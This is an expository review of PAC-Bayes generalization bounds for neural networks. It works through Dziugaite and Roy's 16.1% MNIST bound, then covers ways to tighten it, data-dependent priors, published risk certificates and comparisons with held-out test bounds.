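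Nearly all of B is KL divergence, so the assumption about λ and the other small terms make almost no difference to the limit. For any λ between 0.000005 and 0.037, the 27 would be between 24 and 29, and the limit would change by less than 0.01 percentage points. Dziugaite (2018) notes in *Revisiting Generalization for Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiments, that using a version of the theorem with 2n instead of n inside the logarithm has a negligible effect on the bounds.

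The 5,144 nats average about 0.011 nats per weight across 471,601 weights, compared with 22 nats per weight for the 32-bit code behind the 970% limit. The total is about 7,400 bits, less than a kilobyte. Most weights can therefore vary almost as widely as they do under the prior, and around almost the same values, without increasing the error much.

### Six networks and a control

The table gives all seven experiments. Each column heading shows the number of hidden units per layer, and the number of hidden layers if there is more than one.

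| | 600 | 1,200 | 300 × 2 | 600 × 2 | 1,200 × 2 | 600 × 3 | 600, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD network, training error | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| SGD network, test error | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 50.8% |
| Stochastic network, training error | 2.8% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.8% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Stochastic network, test error | 3.4% | 3.5% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 3.2% | 50.3% |
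| PAC-Bayes bound | 16.1% | 17.9% | 17.0% | 18.6% | 22.3% | 20.1% | 135.2% |
| KL divergence (nats) | 5,144 | 5,977 | 5,791 | 6,534 | 8,558 | 7,861 | 201,131 |
| Weights | 471,601 | 943,201 | 326,101 | 832,201 | 2,384,401 | 1,192,801 | 471,601 |
| VC dimension, upper limit (millions) | 26 | 56 | 26 | 66 | 187 | 121 | 26 |

Among the networks trained on true labels, the largest has seven times as many weights as the smallest, yet all their bounds lie between 16.1% and 22.3%. Dziugaite and Roy found this remarkable because a bound based on counting weights would grow much faster with network size.

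However, the bounds do not rank the networks in order of test error, so nobody could have used them to pick the best architecture. Among the networks trained on true labels, the one with three hidden layers has the lowest test error in both its SGD and stochastic forms, but the second-highest bound. The 600-unit network has the lowest bound, but its SGD form is tied for the highest test error. The differences in test error are small, and for the stochastic networks they may be mostly chance.

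The reconstruction above also comes within about 0.1 percentage points of the published bound for three of the other five networks trained on true labels. For the other two it is off by about half a point, giving 17.4% instead of 17.9% for the single layer of 1,200 units and 20.6% instead of 20.1% for the three-layer network. Rounding in the table can't explain these differences, but they are too small to change the overall conclusion.

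Each bound has a 3.5% chance of failure, so all six are guaranteed to hold together with only 79% probability. Quoting the lowest of the six is also a form of selection, so the chance that the quoted bound fails may exceed 3.5%. A union bound corrects for this by adding ln 6, or 1.8 nats, to the complexity term, which leaves the 16.1% practically unchanged.

### Which network the 16.1% covers

The 16.1% is a bound on the true error of the stochastic network, whose test error is 3.4%, not on that of the SGD network, whose test error is 1.8%. The 16.1% and 1.8% figures often appear side by side, as if the theorem bounded the SGD network's true error. But a Gaussian posterior gives any single setting of the weights probability zero, so the theorem could hold even if the SGD network were much worse than the networks around it.

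Dziugaite and Roy let the center of each posterior move away from the SGD weights during the optimization, and say they needed this to get bounds as tight as they did. To check how far the centers had moved, they drew 10,000 networks from each posterior and measured distances from the center in units of each weight's standard deviation. For every network trained on true labels, the SGD weights were closer to the center than all 10,000 draws.

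Dziugaite and Roy conclude that the region covered by the stochastic network contains the SGD solution. This is correct, but it shows little when there are 471,601 weights. A typical draw is about one standard deviation from the center per weight, so the SGD weights would still be inside the region if they were nine-tenths of a standard deviation from the center on average. Practically no draws land near the center in so many dimensions, so an average over draws need not reflect what happens there.

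The SGD network performed better than the stochastic one on the test set, but the theorem does not prove that it would. Dziugaite and Roy are open about this distinction. The paper's title has the word "stochastic" in parentheses, and Roy and Džiugaitė (2017) write in their conference slides, *Deep Neural Networks*, that the bounds, strictly speaking, apply to "a random perturbation of the SGD solution".

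The theorem limits only the average error over draws, so with a bound of 16.1%, up to 32% of the draws could still be no better than guessing. Dziugaite and Roy wrote that they would like tighter control over how the error varies between draws, and over the error of the network at the center. They thought that extending the result from stochastic networks to ordinary ones might require additional structure. They had suggested one candidate, the *margin*, in the first version of the paper, from March 2017. The margin measures how strongly the network's output favors the correct class.

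### Coin-flip labels

The last column of the table shows a control, the 600-unit network that had almost memorized coin-flip labels. Dziugaite and Roy searched for a posterior as before, but with smaller initial variances and 500,000 smaller steps. The KL divergence was 201,131 nats, about 39 times that for true labels. The factor is only approximate because the settings differed, but the KL divergence clearly depends on the labels.

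The 135.2% in the table is √(B/2) without the training error. Dziugaite and Roy reported it this way because the bound is vacuous once this term exceeds 100%, and the first version of the paper gives the bound as 1.0. Solving the kl form exactly would give about 98.9%, which is below 100% but nearly twice the error of guessing.

Dziugaite and Roy point out that the optimization would ideally have returned to the prior when the labels were random. The KL divergence would then have been zero and the training error about 50%, giving a much better bound of about 52%, close to the true error of 50%. Instead, the stochastic network fitted most of the random labels, with a training error of 11.2%. The optimization therefore doesn't always find the best posterior, so a better search might also improve the bounds for true labels.

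### Two older kinds of bound

For comparison, Dziugaite and Roy computed upper limits on the networks' VC dimension, which range from 26 million to 187 million. These upper limits don't prove that a VC bound is vacuous, because the real VC dimension could be lower. But the number of weights is typically a lower limit on the VC dimension, and every network has at least 5.9 times as many weights as there are images.

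The appendix tests the bound that became vacuous within the first pass through the data. This bound measures the size of the weights by their *path norm*. For a network with one hidden layer, the path norm is the sum, over all paths from an input through a hidden unit to the output, of the absolute value of the product of the two weights on the path. A theorem by Behnam Neyshabur, Ryota Tomioka and Nathan Srebro limits the Rademacher complexity of the set of networks whose path norm is at most φ. The main parts of the resulting bound on true error are a version of the training error that counts an image as at least partly wrong unless its margin reaches some threshold γ, and a penalty proportional to φ/γ.

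For a network with one hidden layer and 55,000 MNIST images, the penalty is about 0.09 · φ/γ, so it reaches 100% when the path norm φ is about 11 times the required margin γ. With the usual starting weights, the 600-unit network has a path norm of about 390 before training begins. Dziugaite and Roy had to start from weights 400 times smaller to get any useful measurement. Training then increased the margins, but it increased the path norm much faster. The bound was still vacuous, even though they chose γ after the fact and left out the correction for that choice, which makes the bound look better than it is.

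Dziugaite and Roy describe this result as somewhat surprising. The accepted explanation for why large networks generalize rested on bounds of this type, which most theorists assumed were loose but essentially right. Dziugaite argues in the thesis that a vacuous bound does not establish generalization on its own. It may still rise and fall with the test error across networks, but it is also consistent with a network that has learned nothing. Dziugaite and Roy add that their experiment does not rule out deriving nonvacuous bounds from the same or similar assumptions.

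### What they claimed

Dziugaite and Roy claimed that, as far as they knew, their bounds were the first explicit nonvacuous ones for trained networks with more weights than training examples. They acknowledged the gap between the bounds and the measured error, writing that they "cannot entirely explain the magnitude of generalization". At the same 96.5% confidence, the held-out formula would limit the true error of the 600-unit stochastic network to about 3.9%, a quarter of the PAC-Bayes figure. In their slides, they call the bounds loose, but the only nonvacuous ones in this setting. Alquier calls the result a milestone and credits it with reviving interest in PAC-Bayes bounds.

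Dziugaite and Roy's working hypothesis was that SGD finds good solutions only if a large volume of nearly equally good solutions surrounds them. The idea draws partly on work in physics by Carlo Baldassi and colleagues, who designed algorithms that steer networks with discrete weights toward solutions with many others nearby. The MNIST bounds support part of this hypothesis by showing that such a volume exists near the SGD solutions for these networks and is large enough to imply a true error well below 50%.

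Dziugaite and Roy did not show that SGD must find such regions. They left that as the next question, and suspected that it might hold only for problems where a nearly perfect classifier is possible. Their experiments covered only fully connected networks on a two-class version of MNIST, an easy dataset. They did not know whether the method would work with more classes, other data, or convolutional networks, the usual kind for images.

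Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised a more general objection to flatness at about the same time. They showed that changing a network's weights can turn a flat minimum into a sharp one without changing the function the network computes, so flatness can't be necessary for good performance. Dziugaite and Roy replied in the first version of their paper that flatness can still be part of a sufficient condition, which is all that a bound needs. Their bound also depends on the distance from the starting weights, because the KL divergence grows with it. In their slides, they accordingly credit the "size/flatness/location" of the minima that SGD found on MNIST.

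## Why is the MNIST bound so far above the measured error?

The stochastic 600-unit network gets 3.4% of the test images wrong, while the PAC-Bayes theorem bounds its true error at 16.1%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the KL divergence of 5,144 nats. The table shows the bound the kl formula gives for other training errors and divergences, with the other inputs unchanged from the reconstruction of the 16.1%.

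| Training error | KL divergence (nats) | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 0% | 5,144 | 9.0% |
| 2.8% | 2,572 | 11.0% |
| 2.8% | 300 | 5.0% |
| 2.8% | 0 | 3.3% |

The last row shows that the confidence level and the choice of λ together add only about half a percentage point to the bound. It doesn't describe a real network, because a posterior equal to the prior does no better than guessing.

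The bound also exceeds the sum of its two main terms, 9.0% and 3.3%, because a given divergence allows a wider range of true errors when the training error is above zero. Near the published values, lowering either the divergence by 1,000 nats or the training error by one percentage point would lower the bound by about two percentage points. If the divergence stayed at 5,144 nats, a bound of 5% would require about 860,000 training images rather than the 55,000 used.

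Part of the gap may be unavoidable, because no bound computed from the training data alone can be tight in every case. But some features of the 2017 calculation make the divergence larger than necessary.

### Independent noise

The posterior adds noise to each weight independently, which makes the bound's KL term larger than necessary when the network depends on combinations of weights. Suppose ten weights affect the network only through their sum, and the sum can vary with a standard deviation of only 0.1 before errors increase. The prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 1. With independent noise, each weight's standard deviation can be only about 0.03, and narrowing all ten adds about 29.5 nats to the KL term. A posterior with correlated noise could narrow the sum alone and leave the other nine directions as wide as under the prior, which would add only 3.0 nats.

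Dziugaite and Roy suggest looking for small groups of strongly dependent weights and learning the correlations within each group. Learning the correlations between all the weights isn't practical, because 471,601 weights have about 111 billion pairs. They also suggest replacing the Gaussian with a distribution that follows the shape of the loss more closely, such as a Gibbs posterior confined to the neighborhood of the solution. The divergence of a Gibbs posterior is hard to compute, though, because it involves an integral over all the weights that has no simple formula for a neural network.

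### Swapping hidden units

A network's error depends only on the function it computes, and many settings of the weights compute the same function. Ideally, the bound would use the divergence between the prior and posterior distributions over functions, which is never larger than the divergence over weights. Nobody knows how to compute the divergence over functions for a realistic network, but researchers can study the effect of particular symmetries.

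Because swapping hidden units doesn't change the function, the 600 units have 600! (600 factorial) equivalent arrangements. Let S be a finite set of such symmetries and |S| the number of symmetries in it. To symmetrize a posterior Q, draw weights from Q and then apply a symmetry chosen at random from S. The resulting distribution, Q^S, makes the same predictions as Q. Dziugaite and Roy prove that if every symmetry in S leaves the prior P unchanged, then

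KL(Q^S‖P) = KL(Q‖P) − KL(Q‖Q^S).

Symmetrizing can therefore only lower the divergence. The reduction is at most ln|S|, because Q has weight 1/|S| in the mixture Q^S, so its density is at most |S| times that of Q^S. For 600 hidden units, this limit is ln(600!), or about 3,242 nats.

The lemma applies only to priors that stay the same when units are swapped. A prior centered on random starting weights changes, so we can't subtract 3,242 from 5,144, which would lower the bound to about 9.5%. Centering the prior at zero would meet the lemma's condition but add about 118,000 nats, far more than the 3,242 saved. This also suggests that the arrangement of the units explains only a small part of what Dziugaite and Roy gained by centering the prior on the starting weights.

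Even with a suitable prior, the exact reduction would be hard to compute because Q^S is a mixture of 600! distributions. Dziugaite and Roy found no useful lower bound on KL(Q‖Q^S), so they could not use any of the reduction to tighten their generalization bound.

### Rescaling hidden units

ReLU networks have another symmetry, which is continuous. Multiplying all the weights into a hidden unit, including its bias, by 10 makes its output ten times as large, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the change. A unit with an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.1 therefore computes the same function as one with both weights equal to 1. But under a prior centered at zero with a standard deviation of 1, the distance term in the KL divergence is 50 nats for the first and 1 nat for the second. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*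 that rescaling can make the divergence arbitrarily large without changing any prediction.

The PAC-Bayes bound provably still holds if the divergence treats weight settings that differ only by rescaling as the same. However, this divergence generally has no closed formula, even when both distributions are Gaussian. It involves products of the weights along each path through the network. These products are not Gaussian, and they are dependent because different paths share weights.

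Instead, Rouchouse and colleagues compute an upper limit on it. They rescale each hidden unit of the posterior by a fixed factor and look for the factors that give the smallest divergence. For a Gaussian prior centered at zero, exactly one set of factors is best, and an algorithm that adjusts one unit at a time using an explicit formula always converges to it.

They tested this on fully connected MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights, and on a convolutional network with 5.2 million weights that classifies CIFAR-10 with 86% accuracy. Rescaling typically reduced the divergence to about a quarter and the bound to about half. Some bounds fell from above 100% to below it. The bound shrinks less than the divergence because its penalty grows roughly as the square root of the divergence.

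A fourfold reduction in the divergence would lower the bound for the 600-unit network from 16.1% to about 8.0%. But Rouchouse and colleagues tested priors centered at zero, and their proof that the algorithm finds the best factors also assumes such a prior. The reduction is probably smaller when the prior is centered on the starting weights, because training tends to keep much of their scale.

### Complexity that doesn't grow with the network

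*Singular learning theory*, developed by Sumio Watanabe, measures how much of the prior lies close to the best possible weights. The share of the prior whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks roughly like ε^a as ε approaches zero, where a is called the *real log canonical threshold*. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, a is d/2, but it can be much smaller if many weight settings compute the same function. For example, suppose a model with two weights outputs w₁ · w₂ · x and the correct output is always zero. The model is exactly right whenever either weight is zero, and a is 1/2 instead of 1.

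Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, use this exponent to bound the *excess loss*, the amount by which the average true loss exceeds the best possible. For a Gibbs posterior with a suitable λ, their bound has the form

excess loss ≤ (K/n) · (a ln n + ln(2/δ) + C),

where K depends on the loss and the noise in the data, and C does not depend on n. For ReLU networks that predict numerical values, a is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that computes the true function. The size of the trained network doesn't affect this limit, provided that the trained network can represent the true function.

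Wang and Yang give a formula but do not compute a bound from it for any trained network. They leave C unspecified, and the limit on a depends on the true function, which is unknown. The constant K is also large. For 55,000 examples, even with no noise and C left out, the formula exceeds the largest possible squared error unless the smallest true network has fewer than about 320 parameters. A single hidden unit connected to 784 pixels has more than that.

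*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026) reports computed bounds of 8.8% to 16.1% for six networks trained on all ten MNIST classes, with between 7,850 and 4.2 million weights. The prior is over possible data distributions instead of weights, and it is a *Dirichlet process*, a standard way of generating random probability distributions. Training turns each data distribution into a network, so a prior and posterior over data distributions determine a prior and posterior over networks. The divergence between the prior and posterior over networks is at most the divergence between those over data distributions.

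This much is correct, but the next step uses a lower limit on the divergence between data distributions where the theorem needs an upper limit. Vashishtha divides the input space into 256 cells and computes the divergence from the number of training images in each cell. Grouping images into cells discards information, which can only lower the divergence.

With a continuous prior like the paper's, the full divergence is infinite, because distributions drawn from the posterior give positive probability to the exact training images, while those drawn from the prior almost never do. The error is clearest in the extreme case of a single cell. The computed divergence is then zero, so the theorem would guarantee a tiny generalization gap for any training method, including one that memorizes random labels. All six published values, each the training error plus 8.7 percentage points, are therefore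 not valid bounds.

### From a stochastic network to a fixed one

The noise in the weights also raises the 600-unit network's training error from 0.1% to 2.8% and its test error from 1.8% to 3.4%. If the training error had stayed at 0.1% with the same divergence, the bound would have been about 9.5%. But the optimization leaves this much noise in the weights because reducing it would raise the divergence.

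The bound also applies only to the stochastic network, which few people would use in practice. One way to get a deterministic classifier is to draw many networks from the posterior and let them vote on each image. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half the networks are wrong, so the vote's true error is at most twice the networks' average true error. For the 600-unit network, this gives a limit of 32.2%, which is still better than guessing. Voting usually works much better than this worst case, but each prediction requires running many networks.

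For some shallow networks, an exact formula can replace part of this averaging. If a unit outputs only the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs, its weights have Gaussian noise, and all input vectors have the same length, then its average output is a smooth S-shaped function of the noiseless sum. A deterministic network with this activation function therefore behaves like the average of many noisy ones. In 2022 Felix Biggs and Benjamin Guedj derived PAC-Bayes bounds for deterministic networks with one hidden layer and inputs scaled to the same length. The networks used either this activation function or GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The bounds were nonvacuous for networks trained with ordinary SGD on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. They do not cover the digit networks of Dziugaite and Roy, which use ReLU.

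For deeper networks, the usual approach relies on margins. If the noise changes the output by less than the margin, the noisy and noiseless networks make the same decision. One way to guarantee this for unseen images is to multiply together limits on how much each layer can amplify a change in its input, but the product grows quickly with depth. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, describe bounds based on the size of the weights as vacuous even for relatively small networks.

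Than and Phan propose a bound that applies directly to a trained network of any size. They divide the input space into 200 regions without using the training data, and compute a penalty from the number of training images in each region. The only other assumptions are i.i.d. data and a bounded loss. They test the bound on 30 networks trained on ImageNet, with up to 645 million weights. At a stated confidence of at least 95%, the limits on error range from 30.0% to 55.9%, depending on the network and the choice of regions. The 30.0% limit is for a large vision transformer (an image network built like a language model) with a test error of 20.3%.

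The theorem behind these limits is false. For a given choice of regions, its penalty is the same for every network and every set of labels, and in these experiments it is at most 36.7 percentage points. The Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on ImageNet with random labels is a counterexample. It got only 4.8% of those labels wrong, so the theorem would limit its true error to about 41.5%, but the true error of any network on random labels in 1,000 classes is 99.9%.

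In their proof, Than and Phan mistakenly treat the trained network as fixed and the training images as independent of it, even though training fitted the network to those images. The held-out bound can't be used on training images for the same reason. The step would be valid for images the network was not trained on, but the held-out bound is much tighter for those. With 50,000 such images, even its looser square-root form adds only about half a percentage point to the test error.

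## How tight do bounds get when some of the data choose the prior?

A prior may depend on training data, as long as the bound doesn't use the same data. If one part of the training set is enough to predict roughly where the trained weights will end up, centering the prior there makes the KL divergence nearly zero. For one MNIST network, this lowered the bound from 21.7% to less than 2%. But the bound then serves almost the same purpose as an ordinary test set, which usually works better.

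### Splitting the training data

The method has four steps:

1. Split the training examples at random into two parts.
2. Train a network on the first part in the usual way, and center the prior on its weights.
3. Start the posterior at the prior, and train it on all the examples by minimizing a PAC-Bayes bound.
4. Compute the final bound from the posterior's error on the second part only, with n equal to the number of examples in that part.

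Choosing the prior with the first part of the data is valid because the examples are independent. Once the first part is known, the prior is fixed and the second part is still an i.i.d. sample. The theorem holds for every posterior at once, so the posterior can depend on both parts. The prior can't depend on the second part, and n is the number of examples in the second part only.

With a prior centered on the random starting weights, the divergence reflects everything the network learned. With a learned prior, it reflects only what the second part of the data added, so it is much smaller. But the data used to learn the prior no longer count toward n, so if half the data are used this way, the divergence has to fall by more than half before the bound improves.

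### Can a prior without data do as well?

For a PAC-Bayes bound that is linear in the divergence, such as Catoni's, the best prior on average for someone who knows the data distribution but has not seen the training set is the *oracle prior*, the average of the posteriors that training would produce over all possible training sets. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* that a prior learned from part of the actual data can give a tighter bound than the oracle prior.

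Their example is a linear classifier trained on 100 examples, most of whose inputs are pure noise. Training goes through the examples once, and the t-th step has size 1/t, so the first example has 100 times the influence of the last. The noise in the early examples therefore strongly affects the final weights, and no prior fixed in advance can reflect it. Even the oracle prior gives a bound above 100%, while a prior that depends on the first 24 examples gives a bound of about 15%.

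Dziugaite and colleagues found something similar in neural networks. They trained one network on the first part of the data and another on all of it. Both started from the same weights and initially saw the same examples in the same order. The more data the first network saw, the better its weights predicted those of the second. With the posterior centered exactly on the weights SGD found, they got a bound of about 11% on MNIST. The best published bound they compared it with, for a compressed network, was 46%. But the bound became looser when they trained to a lower training error, apparently because the extra training moved the weights in ways the first part of the data didn't predict.

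They also minimized the bound directly, which lets the posterior's center move. For ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, this gave an error of about 20% and a bound of about 23%. Ordinary training reached an error of about 16%.

### A certificate of 1.55% on MNIST

In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) applied the four steps to larger convolutional networks. They call the computed value of a bound for one trained predictor a *risk certificate*. They trained the prior's center on half of MNIST, or on 50% to 70% of CIFAR-10, using *dropout*, which randomly switches off units during training to limit overfitting. All weights had the same prior standard deviation, chosen from seven values between 0.005 and 0.1.

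To train the posterior, they replaced the classification error with a *cross-entropy* loss, which is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. They capped and rescaled this loss to lie between 0 and 1, as the theorem requires. Their main training formula was

(√(q + c/2) + √(c/2))²,

where q is the training loss and c is the right-hand side of the PAC-Bayes theorem. It comes from the inequality kl(q, p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p), which is tighter than Pinsker's when the true error p is below 25%. They computed the final certificates from the actual classification error in the same way as Dziugaite and Roy, again with 96.5% confidence.

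The table shows the results for this training formula. "Prior's test error" refers to the single network at the center of the prior.

| Data and network | Data used for the prior | Prior's test error | Stochastic network's test error | Published certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | none | 87.92% | 9.21% | 31.55% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 50% | 2.02% | 2.02% | 2.79% |
| MNIST, convolutional | none | 94.78% | 5.13% | 21.65% |
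| MNIST, convolutional | 50% | 1.04% | 1.04% | 1.55% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% | 14.90% | 14.63% | 18.06% |

These networks distinguish all ten classes, so random guessing has an error of 90%. The data-free certificates therefore aren't directly comparable with the 16.1% for two classes.

For the convolutional MNIST network, the divergence was about 6,200 nats with the data-free prior and less than ten with the learned one. If prior and posterior have the same width, 6,200 nats corresponds to a distance of about 111 standard deviations between their centers, and ten nats to less than five. The posterior stayed very close to the learned prior and had the same test error. On CIFAR-10, the posterior's test error was about a quarter of a percentage point lower than the learned prior's.

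Some training objectives let the posterior move further from the prior. For a nine-layer CIFAR-10 network with half the data used to choose the prior, one of these objectives lowered the test error from the prior's 25.2% to 23.1%. But its certificate was 37.3%, compared with 29.0% for an objective that left the test error slightly above the prior's.

The published certificates for learned priors appear to be too low. With another training formula, the 15-layer network has a training error of 15.48% and a certificate of 16.67%. Its prior used 35,000 of the 50,000 images, leaving n = 15,000 for the bound. With that n, the kl form gives at least 16.8% for that training error, even if the divergence is zero. The published value fits the formula with n = 50,000, and the MNIST certificates fit n = 60,000 instead of 30,000. Recalculating from the rounded figures with the correct n gives about 20.6%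 instead of 18.06%, about 17.6% instead of 16.67%, and 1.6% to 1.7% instead of 1.55%. The data-free certificates are unaffected because their bounds use the whole training set.

Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet (2021) obtained tighter certificates for the same architectures in *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes*, and their published CIFAR-10 penalties match the correct number of held-out images. They optimized the classification error itself, which is possible because a stochastic network's probability of error changes smoothly as the weight distribution shifts, unlike a single network's error count. If the last layer's weights are Gaussian and the earlier layers are held fixed, the outputs are also Gaussian, so this probability and its slope are easy to estimate.

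With data-free priors, this lowered the certificate for the convolutional MNIST network from 21.65% to 13.48%. With a learned prior, the certificates were 1.44% on MNIST and, for the 15-layer network, 15.95% on CIFAR-10. But again, training the posterior contributed little, lowering the error on the half of MNIST that the prior had not seen from the prior's 1.08% to 1.04%.

### Tighter formulas for training

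García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates for neural networks*, returned to data-free priors. They argued that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, learning the prior amounts to a train-test split with extra machinery. They proved two new inequalities that are easier to use in training than the exact kl form. One gives

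true error ≤ q + c + √(2qc),

which is the formula of Tolstikhin and Seldin with c in place of 2c. For a training error of 2% and c = 0.01405, it gives 5.8%, compared with 7.2% for the older formula, 6.2% for the quadratic formula of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, and 5.3% for the exact kl form. The other inequality replaces 2p with 2p(1 − q) in the denominator of the one behind the quadratic formula, which helps most when the training error is high.

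The final certificates still come from the exact kl form. The inequalities matter during training, where they determine how the optimization weights the training error against the divergence. García-Pérez and colleagues also show how to avoid approximations by differentiating the equation kl(q, p) = c, which the exact limit p satisfies, to find how p changes with q and c. They credit the idea to a 2009 paper on linear classifiers and write that later work seemed to have overlooked it, but Clerico and colleagues had already trained neural networks on the exact bound.

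Their method for optimizing classification error relies on the fact that, in their training runs, classification error was roughly proportional to cross-entropy. They estimate the ratio during training and use it to convert changes in one into changes in the other. On MNIST, with the fully connected architecture in the table, the best average certificate was 32.5%. When they instead tuned the weight on the divergence by hand, all three of their training formulas reached 31.5%, practically the same as the 31.55% that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues published. Better formulas reduced the need for tuning but did not lower the best certificate for this architecture.

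On CIFAR-10, their best average certificate was 73.8%, for a four-layer network with only 9,946 weights. A version with 315,722 weights got 75.8%. Both certificates are better than guessing but much looser than those with learned priors. For larger networks, the optimization left the posterior at the prior, and the bounds were vacuous.

The abstract of the 2025 preprint describes these as the first nonvacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10. This is wrong as worded, because Dziugaite and colleagues had reported a bound of about 23% in 2020, and the bounds of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues remain far below 90% after the correction to n. The body of the preprint makes clear that the claim covers only bounds without data-dependent priors. The version published in August 2026, *Advances in PAC-Bayesian certification of deep neural networks* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernandez and Shawe-Taylor,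 2026), claims only the first "non data-dependent" bounds on classification error for CIFAR-10. This is still too broad, because Sanae Lotfi and colleagues had obtained such bounds in 2022 by compressing networks.

### Thirteen cases out of fourteen

If the second part of the data never influences the prior, it can also serve as a test set for the network at the prior's center. In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) compared the held-out bound for this network with the PAC-Bayes certificate for the posterior in 14 published cases. The held-out bound was lower in 13 of them. The table shows five of the cases, the first three of which use tabular data on emails, molecules and electricity prices.

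| Data | Examples outside the prior | PAC-Bayes certificate | Held-out bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 1,840 | 14.0% | 9.4% |
| Bioresponse | 1,500 | 31.8% | 29.1% |
| Electricity | 18,124 | 22.3% | 22.9% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 30,000 | 1.55% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 15,000 | 16.67% | 15.7% |

Picard-Weibel and colleagues give the number of held-out CIFAR-10 images as 18,000. The last row uses a corrected number, which raises the held-out bound by only about 0.1 percentage points.

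The comparison is indirect because the original papers did not report the prior's error on the second part of the data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues instead used its error on the standard test set and calculated what the bound would be if the error on the second part were the same. Clerico and colleagues did report the prior's error on the 30,000 held-out images, which allows a more direct check. That error was 1.08%, which gives a held-out bound of about 1.2%, compared with their PAC-Bayes certificate of 1.44%.

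With 30,000 examples, the confidence term ln(2√n/δ) in the PAC-Bayes theorem is about 9.5 nats, compared with about 3.4 for the held-out bound at the same overall confidence. The PAC-Bayes bound must also allow for sampling error in the estimate of the stochastic network's training error. It is therefore tighter than the held-out bound only if training the posterior lowers the error enough to offset these extra terms and the divergence. In most of the published experiments, the posterior moved too little to achieve this.

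### What the prior has to know

Picard-Weibel and colleagues also proved that if a PAC-Bayes bound depends on the posterior only through its average training error and its divergence from the prior, then the bound's lowest value over all posteriors depends only on how training error is distributed under the prior. Catoni's bound and the kl form are both of this type, but some others, such as those that also use the variance of the loss, are not.

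Suppose several networks make the same number of training mistakes. Moving posterior probability from one of them to another leaves the average training error unchanged, and the divergence is lowest when the posterior divides the probability among them in the same proportions as the prior. The best posterior therefore multiplies each network's prior probability by a factor that depends only on its training error. Finding it requires only a list of the possible training errors with the share of the prior at each. The number of weights and the architecture affect the best bound only by changing this list.

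This helps explain a result that had surprised Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the divergence generally shrank as networks grew from 9 to 13 layers, even though the number of weights rose from about 6 million to 10 million. According to Picard-Weibel and colleagues, the learned priors of the deeper networks already favored low errors more strongly, so moving the posterior away from the prior brought less improvement.

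A second theorem shows that shifting the prior toward networks with lower training errors can only improve the best bound. But the bound depends more on whether the prior gives enough probability to very good classifiers than on the prior's average error. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to two classifiers, one perfect on 500 training examples and the other wrong on half of them. The prior's average error is 25%, but Catoni's bound can be as low as 6.2%, because a posterior that puts all its probability on the perfect classifier has a KL divergence from the prior of only ln 2 nats. If the prior instead puts all its probability on a classifier with a 10% error, the posterior must do the same, and the bound is 15.5%.

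Picard-Weibel and colleagues calculated that, for Catoni's bound to certify a true error of 1.5% with 60,000 examples and 96.5% confidence, the prior must put a probability of more than 5.3 × 10⁻¹² on networks that get less than 1.65% of the training examples wrong. The rough size of this figure follows from the bound itself. Even at zero training error and with the best λ, Catoni's bound is at least √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). For this to be 1.5%, the sum in the numerator can be at most 27 nats. The confidence term, ln(1/δ), is 3.4 nats, which leaves about 23.6 for the divergence. A posterior can therefore concentrate on a region that holds e^(−23.6), or about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, of the prior probability, but not on one that holds much less. The theorem's figure is lower because its proof loses some precision.

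A prior that contains no information about the labels falls far short of this probability. If it labels each of the 60,000 images independently at random, Picard-Weibel and colleagues put the chance of an error below 1.65% at less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. They also consider priors that contain much more information. Suppose the prior already sorts the images perfectly into the ten digits, and only the matching of groups to digits is random. All ten groups get the right label with probability 1/10!, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is enough. But if the prior sorts the images into 20 equal groups, two for each digit, and labels each group independently at random, all 20 labels must be right, because one wrong group already means a 5% error. The probability that all 20 are right is 10⁻²⁰, which is too small.

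The threshold is much lower for the kl form, which most neural network certificates use. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that a tighter bound would lower it, but don't say by how much. With 60,000 examples and classifiers that have no training error, the kl form can certify 1.5% at a divergence of up to about 897 nats, so a share of about 10⁻³⁹⁰ of the prior would be enough. If the best classifiers have a training error of 1%, the divergence can be only about 48 nats, and the required share rises to about 10⁻²¹. The figure of 5.3 × 10⁻¹² therefore results mostly from using Catoni's bound. The theorem behind it still applies to the kl form, and a low certificate still means that good networks were much more likely under the prior than under blind guessing.

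Learning the prior from data is the easiest way to meet this requirement. However, training on the first part of the data then has to find a network that does well on the second part, and the bound confirms that it did. Picard-Weibel and colleagues conclude that such bounds show that a network generalizes well but don't explain why.

### When is it worth it?

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues argue for *self-certified learning*, which uses the same dataset to train a predictor and to certify it. A held-out bound covers only the network trained without the held-out examples, so a network retrained on all the data has no certificate. The PAC-Bayes bound certifies a posterior that has learned from every example.

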